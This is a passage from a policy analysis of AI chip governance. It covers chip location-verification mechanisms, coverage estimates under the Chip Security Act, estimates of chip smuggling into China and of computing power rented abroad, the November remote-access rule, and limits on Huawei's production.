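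The argument is much less plausible for a company in a third country. A smuggling company in Malaysia makes money by selling Chinese customers chips they can't buy directly. Those customers can get Huawei chips at home, so a smuggler that switched to Huawei would have nothing to sell, and it therefore has to fake the chip's location or get the chip into China before anyone notices. A cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese developers has no reason to switch either, because location checks don't detect rented computing power.

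Legitimate cloud companies also depend on Nvidia for future chips. Udinmwen reports that Nvidia has told foreign providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. A company that does most of its business outside China would lose a lot by switching to chips that many of its customers don't want.

Criminal groups would probably attract attention if they tried to buy 100,000 AI chips, so the argument that they could simply switch to chips without these mechanisms is weak for large-scale training. But a group that only wants to run or adapt an existing model needs far fewer chips. It could use older processors, rent a few chips under a false name or break into someone else's account, and a location check would flag none of these. So these checks may well miss criminals because they need few chips, not because they are unusually determined. Whether they could do serious harm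 with so little computing power is a separate question.

A domestic developer that refuses to comply has plenty of money but is much easier to find. Its staff, offices and bank accounts are within reach of the courts, and a frontier training run takes a large data centre. The developer might train abroad instead, but in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim, who researches the regulation of computing power, suggested that export controls could keep the chips from going overseas. He also said that cloud companies see little of their customers' work but know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which he thought already helps regulators a lot. So a domestic developer that rents its chips can't easily hide a very large run, even if nobody can see what it is training.

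If the law required mechanisms on domestic chips, such a developer would struggle to find enough uncovered ones. It could keep its old chips for a while, but its usual suppliers would sell only covered replacements. Under the House text of the Chip Security Act, though, the developer wouldn't have to switch, because the rule exempts domestic chips.

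## How much of the world's AI computing power would be covered

The House text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. A rule that applied to every chip from an American designer would cover nearly all new AI chips. The most detailed public estimates of who designed the world's AI chips, who owns them and where they are come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI.

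### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of sales by the chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch bases its H100e figures on peak speed with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that major labs now use to train and run models. It adds up sales since 2022 without subtracting retired chips.

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so the evidence differs between designers. In Epoch's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimate Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing revenue by average prices. For Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), they start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. They estimate sales of Amazon's Trainium chips mainly from the size of two large data centres, and Huawei's sales from other analysts' counts. Epoch is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident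 in Amazon's. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, just under a fifth. The sales estimates imply about 1.8 million for Amazon's chips (9 per cent) and 710,000 for Huawei's (3.5 per cent). Nvidia and AMD supplied the remaining two-thirds. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so Nvidia's share was about 65 per cent or a little less.

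Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the stock of these chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, while Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent. To divide up Nvidia's sales, it starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, splits that half using analysts' reports, and checks the result against what the customers spend on equipment and buildings. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost everything they use, own very little.

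Epoch estimates the location of chips separately, from customs records and Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data, the American share of each year's supply was 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, so the average chip there is much slower than elsewhere.

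China's share is about twice as large by location as by ownership, partly because the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise the ownership figure to about 8 per cent.

### Coverage under different rules

The House text covers only exported chips, and about 22 per cent of new computing power went to countries other than the United States in the first half of 2026. Some of that was on Huawei chips, which an American rule can't cover. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or about 2.5 per cent of the world's total. That leaves about 20 per cent of new computing power that the Act could cover.

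Actual coverage could be much lower, because exporters could choose audits or attestations instead of a mechanism. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and they could easily attest that they control their own chips.

Coverage could also be higher if Nvidia found it simpler to put the same firmware in every chip it sells. Domestic chips would then have the feature too, though nobody would have to switch it on. This would especially help when someone buys chips for an American data centre and secretly ships them to China, since those chips would have a mechanism only if the manufacturer had already installed it.

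A mandate on every chip by an American designer would cover far more. If one had applied to all the chips Epoch counts up to the end of 2025, it would have covered about 96 per cent of computing power, missing only Huawei's 3.5 per cent. Analysts disagree about Huawei's 2025 output, which the US Commerce Department put at only 200,000 chips and You and colleagues put at about 800,000, but the lower number would raise world coverage only to about 98 per cent. A more serious gap in the data is that it includes no Chinese designer other than Huawei. If the others had together sold as much computing power as Huawei, coverage would have been about 93 per cent.

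The wording of such a mandate would matter, because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Their TPUs and Trainium chips make up more than a quarter of the world's stock, and a rule that took effect when a designer sold a chip to a customer could miss most of them. A rule for Nvidia alone would cover only about 65 per cent of the stock. An import rule would be harder to avoid, because tech companies have to import almost all the AI chips they buy for use in the United States (Understanding AI, *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, 2026). No such mandate is close to becoming law, though Foster's planned licensing bill comes nearest.

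Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers very little of the world's AI computing power so far. According to Li's Epoch study, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's stock grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that rate it would have reached nearly 50 million H100 equivalents by late November, when Nvidia said that its tool covered over 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would make up 0.2 per cent of the stock if they were all H100s, and only 0.6 per cent even if each did the work of three H100s.

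Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States will raise the share of computing power covered, but it is unclear by how much. About 18 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 is outside both the United States and China. That includes chips from other designers and the foreign data centres of large American companies, so the neoclouds' share must be smaller.

### How quickly older chips lose their share

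All the figures given so far for mandates exclude the chips that owners already have. Coverage would start near zero and rise as owners bought new chips.

It could rise quickly because sales are growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Suppose the world bought 15 million H100e in the year before a mandate, 6 million the year before that, 2.4 million the year before that, and so on back. The stock would then be 25 million, all of it uncovered. Suppose also that every new chip is covered and that nobody retires an old one:

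- In the first year the world buys 37.5 million H100e. The stock rises to 62.5 million, and the old chips are 40 per cent of it.
- In the second year it buys about 94 million. The old chips fall to 16 per cent of a stock of about 156 million.
- In the third year it buys about 234 million, and the old chips fall to about 6 per cent.

After *n* years the old share is 1/2.5ⁿ. The starting amount makes no difference.

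Not every new chip would be covered, however. To find total coverage, multiply the share of new computing power that a rule reaches by the share of the stock bought since it began. This gives the following results if the rule's reach stays constant and no existing chip gains a mechanism:

| Rule | Share of new compute covered | Coverage after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
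| Exported chips only (at most) | 20% | 12% | 17% | 19% |
| All chips by American designers | 97% | 58% | 81% | 91% |

The growth rate is the weakest assumption. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, then growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales grew by half each year instead, the 25 million old H100e would still be 53 per cent of the stock after one year and 19 per cent after three. If sales stayed flat, the old chips would be 36 per cent of the stock after three years.

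The old chips' share might also shrink faster than this. In an earlier Epoch analysis, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated that the world's total had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the old chips would make up 30 per cent of the total after one year and 3 per cent after three.

Peak speed also overstates how well old chips do some tasks. Li used an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, taking many steps over a long text. This depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year rather than 2.6. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the study, says that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can in theory do eight times as much of this work as an H200. But when Epoch tested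 the GB300 with a real model, it reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch also expects the growth to slow, since the move to Nvidia's Blackwell generation brought an unusually large gain.

Chips wear out and owners replace them, which would lower the old chips' share a little further. Epoch AI thinks retirements have only a small effect on the total, because most of the stock is so new. Owners may also resell retired chips instead of scrapping them. If buyers who dislike governance mechanisms pay the most for old chips, the uncovered stock will gradually move towards the people a mandate is meant to constrain.

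In the example, the 25 million uncovered H100e still exist after three years, and they are a smaller share only because the world has so many more chips. Each year of delay before the mandate makes this permanent uncovered stock about 2.5 times larger, and buyers who saw the deadline coming could add to it by ordering early. If the mandate began at the end of 2027, after Commerce had used its year to write the rule, more than 100 million uncovered H100e could remain in use, and whether that matters would depend on who owns them.

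Firmware updates could cut the uncovered share much faster than new sales alone. Nvidia's cryptographic integrity check works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and according to the Russian report, Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's peak computing power by mid-2026. If every Blackwell owner installed a working mechanism on the day a mandate began, the uncovered share would start at 50 per cent and, at the original growth rate, fall to 20 per cent after one year and 8 per cent after two.

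A government might cover much of the world's AI computing power by persuading a few large companies to adopt the mechanisms, since five companies own most of it. But the public demonstration of location verification used H100s, so it doesn't show that owners could update TPUs or Trainium chips in the same way.

### Coverage of one actor's computing power

A mandate on American designers would cover a far smaller share of China's computing power than of the world's. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers, because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Huawei's chips made up about two-thirds of that. A mandate that covered 96 per cent of the world's computing power could have covered only about a third of what Chinese companies owned. Including smuggled chips would raise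 that limit to nearly 60 per cent, but only if their mechanisms still worked after the smugglers had handled them.

Errors in the data also matter much more for a single country than for the world. Using the Commerce Department's lower estimate of Huawei's output would raise world coverage by about two percentage points, but it would raise the limit for Chinese companies from about a third to about a half.

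Old chips also lose their share of computing power more slowly in China than in the world as a whole. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have 4.6 million H100e now, counting domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips, and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. American companies will have designed about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. If a mandate on American designers began today and nobody updated an old chip, the existing 4.6 million would still be 52 per cent of that total. Some of the rest would be new Chinese-designed chips, which the mandate would not cover. If half of the 3.1 million Chinese-designed H100e in the forecast are new, the mandate would cover about 30 per cent of China's computing power, compared with 58 per cent of the world's after one year.

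The Institute's numbers are uncertain. Earlier in 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated China's stock at about 2.8 million H100e, with confidence only that the figure was right to within a factor of ten. That stock probably grew between the two estimates, but they may also include different numbers of smuggled and rented chips, which are the hardest to count.

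American frontier developers are in the opposite position. Anthropic's two largest data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, equal to nearly 900,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the company's total at roughly 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. So the House text would have exempted at least 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power, while a mandate on American designers that included Amazon's own chips would have covered essentially all of it. Export rules and rules for frontier developers therefore need different measures of coverage. A world average would make an export rule look weak even if the rule covered most of the chips that smugglers could buy.

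Renting complicates any measure of coverage based on who owns chips or where they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because many operators rent out their machines remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its computing power this way. If those rented chips had location mechanisms, more of China's computing power would count as covered, but the mechanisms would not limit what Chinese companies could do with the chips.

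## How much escapes through smuggling and rented access

Location mechanisms can expose smuggled chips but not rented ones, so what they could achieve against China depends on how much computing power it gets by each route. Nobody can measure either amount directly, so published estimates rely on indictments, press investigations and a good deal of judgement.

### Epoch's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of the computing power inside China. At the top of the interval, China would have got more computing power from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

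Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI modelled both ends, which should give roughly the same total. The first model, of diversion, has three steps:

1. Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that appear in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.
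2. It reduced this total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China.
3. It divided the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks comes to light, with a median of about 25 per cent.

The third step is the weakest. Epoch AI had no direct evidence on the detection rate, so it looked at tax evasion and corporate fraud, whose detection rates it puts at 25 and 33 per cent. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its 90 per cent range for the detection rate is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

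The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that comes to light. In a rough calculation, using the midpoint of Epoch's assumptions for each large case reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 190,000, and a further 20 per cent discount for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light, the true total is about 610,000. At 10 per cent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it is 190,000. Epoch AI drew all the inputs at random many times instead of using midpoints, and got a median of 530,000 with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

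The second model estimates resale within China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers are easier to find. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). It then raised the total, assuming that only about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers reporters could find. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, which gives 118,000 chips in 2024, or 144,000 after the adjustment. For part of 2025, when Washington had also banned the weaker H20 chip, Epoch AI allowed for much larger vendors. The resale model gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

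Epoch AI averaged the two models' random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and that narrowing would be fully justified only if the models' errors were unrelated. But the models share some evidence. For example, the Financial Times reported that dealers sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips during the H20 ban, and some of those chips may be in the servers described in an indictment that the diversion model uses. The uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

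Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 per cent of the H100e in the diversion list. If Megaspeed turned out to have smuggled nothing, the rough estimate above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. This concentration also makes the 25 per cent detection rate harder to apply. Very large schemes are presumably more likely to attract attention, so investigators may already have found most of the volume even if they have missed most of the smugglers. In that case, dividing by 25 per cent gives too high a total.

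### How other estimates compare

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable.

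ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together, about a third less than Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI says its count of chips is only about a quarter higher than in the other estimates.

These estimates agree partly because they share data and methods. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's method for its resale model. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

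SemiAnalysis provides a more independent check, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that equals about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100 equivalents would be higher. The estimate is from later in 2026 and may include that year's smuggling, so it is compatible with Epoch's number, but it makes the lower end of Epoch's interval look less likely.

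Public records show very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, the two findings together come to about 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the gap between 500 chips and several hundred thousand suggests that officials could not learn the scale of the trade from paperwork even if they read all of it.

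### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Epoch AI reports that the Justice Department has indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on towards China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of the servers reached China, in April and May 2025. They also allege that the front company had no room to store or use the servers and that brokers sent most of them to China, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them arrived. Prosecutors had not proved the allegations in court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

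Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to 111,000 H100 equivalents, but they may not be in China, so Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them could be there.

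El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped send at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. At Epoch's conversion rate for Megaspeed, that would be about 490,000 H100e, nearly three-quarters of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling. The claim is unconfirmed, and $7.5 billion is more than Megaspeed's known imports, so it may include later shipments, other importers or chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair* reports that Singapore found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence, though it said she had given inaccurate information and understated her role. Singapore's wider investigation continues.

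Huang acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several hands. He said the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, though he is hardly a neutral witness on this, and that it was still investigating. The Justice Department is investigating too.

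Huang said he learned of the federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in the summer of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). Investigators had therefore been suspicious for at least half a year before the listing, a delay that matters for judging a mechanism.

### What location checks would have shown

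If every chip in these cases had carried a working location mechanism, and the rules had required each chip to reply from its declared site within 60 days of delivery, officials could have seen the Megaspeed discrepancy in 2024 or earlier as a growing list of chips that had never replied. The list would not have shown that the chips were in China. But if they were in another Malaysian building, a successful check could have cleared the company just as quickly.

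A deadline for the first reply would matter even more in the Supermicro case, because the alleged front company could not have installed most of its servers. Without a deadline, officials might have mistaken the silence for an ordinary construction delay. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China over two months, which is about 29,000 H100e on Epoch's figures. At that rate, about 43,000 H100e would have got through if officials had needed 60 days to see the first missed replies and 30 more to stop deliveries. The whole alleged scheme amounted to 141,000 H100e, so a response that quick would have prevented perhaps two-thirds of the smuggling.

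In the most recent case, American authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 whom they accuse of sending over $300 million of GPU servers to China with paperwork listing Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español. Checking a chip's location against its declared country is designed to catch this. Such checks would do less about the smallest cases, such as the student with six chips on Epoch's list, because no agency would investigate six chips that stopped responding. But small cases make up little of the known volume, so ignoring them would matter little if the undiscovered cases are similar.

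Earlier warnings would help only if someone acted on them. Hendrix's transcript records Senator Elizabeth Warren's allegation that the Commerce Department cleared Nvidia's exports and "reportedly muzzled investigators who were looking into Megaspeed". If she is right, the department had enough information to be suspicious and chose not to pursue the case. Limited resources are a more ordinary obstacle. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

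### Inspections and location checks

Officials could also send inspectors, as they sometimes do already, with mixed results. One order of 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, according to a report that Epoch AI quotes. Epoch AI counts the order as a successful diversion, so the inspection apparently did not prevent it.

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation as ways of checking where a chip is. It judged each method by whether an outsider can verify the result, whether the result is accurate, whether the method is secure against cheating, and whether officials can repeat it. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and ping-based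 checks, which time a chip's reply to a server, met all four criteria.

CSET then simulated over 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of inspections, much as Burga suggested.

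The simulation measured detection, not how many chips stay out of China. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost to smugglers could deter some of them, but "exactly how much is unknowable". He also said that ping-based checks have serious limitations. The study is therefore good evidence for choosing location checks over mass inspections, but weaker evidence of how much either would reduce smuggling.

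It also bears on the Chip Security Act, which may let exporters use audits alone. Laiba Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out a further problem with that option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, as she says nuclear inspections are. Commerce could fix this when it writes the rule. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence may not meet CSET's standard either, since Nvidia hasn't shown that an outsider can verify the result.

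### When officials can find a chip but not disable it

A location check does not disable a smuggled chip, so finding chips can reduce only future smuggling. Nvidia and other suppliers could stop selling to the companies that diverted the chips, and might also refuse to repair particular machines or supply spare parts for them. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, but that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

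How much location checks reduce smuggling depends on how quickly a new ring replaces one that officials have shut down. Suppose a ring moves 5,000 chips a month and officials take two years to close it. If a successor needs six months to get going, smuggling averages 4,000 chips a month over the long run. If location checks let officials close each ring in six months, the average falls by 38 per cent, to 2,500. But if successors need only one month, the same faster closures reduce the average by only 11 per cent, from 4,800 to about 4,300.

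Shell companies are cheap to set up, which points to the shorter gap. But a new company can't easily order thousands of the newest servers right away, and Nvidia or a server maker may question an unknown buyer. The large known schemes ran through an established server maker and a big cloud company, which are harder to replace than a shell company. If smuggling is as concentrated as it appears in Epoch's list, faster detection could cut it substantially. If the trade is mostly small dealers, as some reporting from inside China suggests, faster detection would cut it much less.

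An operating licence would stop newly smuggled chips too, but not the 660,000 H100e in Epoch's estimate, which carry no such mechanism.

### What Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting is probably a larger source of computing power for China than smuggling. ChinaTalk simulated it in the same way, starting from data centres that Chinese companies are known to use. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk added projects for Alibaba and Tencent and a multiplier for unreported rentals. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

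The result was about 1 million H100e, which ChinaTalk calls "the mother of all uncertainties". It is the largest of the four sources that ChinaTalk counted:

| Source of China's computing power | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total | Would a location check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | No, the chips are where the exporter declared |
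| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | No, they carry no mechanism |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | No, they are allowed to be in China |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | Yes, if the chips carry a working mechanism |

On these figures, if every exported chip had carried a perfect location mechanism from the start, those mechanisms could have flagged a sixth of the computing power available to China. Using Epoch's higher smuggling estimate, the share is about 23 per cent, or 12 to 42 per cent across the estimate's interval. Epoch's own figure is higher, at a third, because it leaves rented chips out of the total.

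Estimates of the rented share are no more reliable than those of the smuggled share. An earlier ChinaTalk figure was about a fifth, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* gives two-fifths. In October 2026, Aqib Zakaria, who made the estimate, still cited almost a million rented H100e in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. The global stock had grown a great deal by then, so this is probably the old number repeated.

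The delay in sending data over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, contrary to what ChinaTalk suggested. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and collect results. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article made much the same point, and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

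Until November 2026 most of this renting was legal, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called it "a path of least resistance". Rented and smuggled chips were never perfect substitutes, since a company that could have rented legally in Malaysia but paid extra for smuggled servers must have wanted something renting did not offer, such as keeping its data and hardware at home.

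### The November rule on remote access

Since 19 November, a BIS rule on remote access has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give companies based in China or certain other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide and treats linked data centres as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also apply to chips that a foreign operator already has, if the operator later begins to use them for such customers.

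BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a century. The limit would stop frontier training at any one site, but would still allow training smaller models and running existing ones.

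Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies headquartered in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the four Southeast Asian countries import far more AI chips than the size of their economies would suggest. Smuggling could explain this, but so could legal chip rental and ordinary investment in data centres.

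Enforcement will depend largely on what data centres know and disclose about their customers. BIS expects suppliers to ask foreign operators whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. If an operator can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A location mechanism would help a little by showing officials how many chips a data centre holds, so they could judge whether its declared customers plausibly need that many.

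The rule has two weak points that no on-chip mechanism would fix. First, the licence duty arises when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad, so Chinese companies may be able to rent chips in the United States. ChinaTalk calls this the Northern Virginia problem, after the region with the most data centres. Second, BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, which would give the rule's opponents a good argument in court.

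If the rule holds, it may push some demand back towards smuggling. Chinese companies could begin to lose rented capacity in February 2027. The House text of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce until about the end of that year to require any security mechanism on exported chips. So for most of 2027, smuggled chips could become more valuable before location checks make them easier to find.

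## How far Chinese chips can replace covered ones

A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in February 2027 could order from Huawei instead of looking for a smuggler. Whether that would make up for the loss depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make and how well those chips do the company's work. Money alone won't ensure enough chips or good enough ones, because American and allied export controls also restrict the machines and memory the factories need.

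### What limits Chinese production

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories are behind in making both.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. It uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. In a study of Huawei updated in September 2026, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

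Yield, the share of dies that work, makes this worse because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur evenly across the silicon, the yield is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would work.

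The same formula gives a yield of about 18 per cent for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and 35 per cent for the 400 mm² dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The 70 per cent is only an assumption, but these estimates show why Huawei probably chose smaller dies. They would give it about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, the disc on which factories make chips.

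That choice results in a weaker chip. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 as about half as powerful as an H100, which Nvidia launched four years earlier. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire noted that Huawei's own plans showed the 950 would be less powerful than the 910C. He took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most of the earlier dies. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC logic and Korean memory.

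In 2026, however, HBM limits Huawei more than logic does. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it this year. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could supply:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from | Approximate H100e |
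|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch AI gives the unit numbers and a total of 880,000 H100e. The last column splits that total by counting each 950 as half an H100. On this rough split, foreign memory supports about 44 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output and Chinese HBM only 14 per cent. Governance mechanisms on American chips would not affect the foreign share, because the smugglers here are moving memory, not processors.

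The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If none of those 240,000 chips appeared, Huawei's output for the year would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

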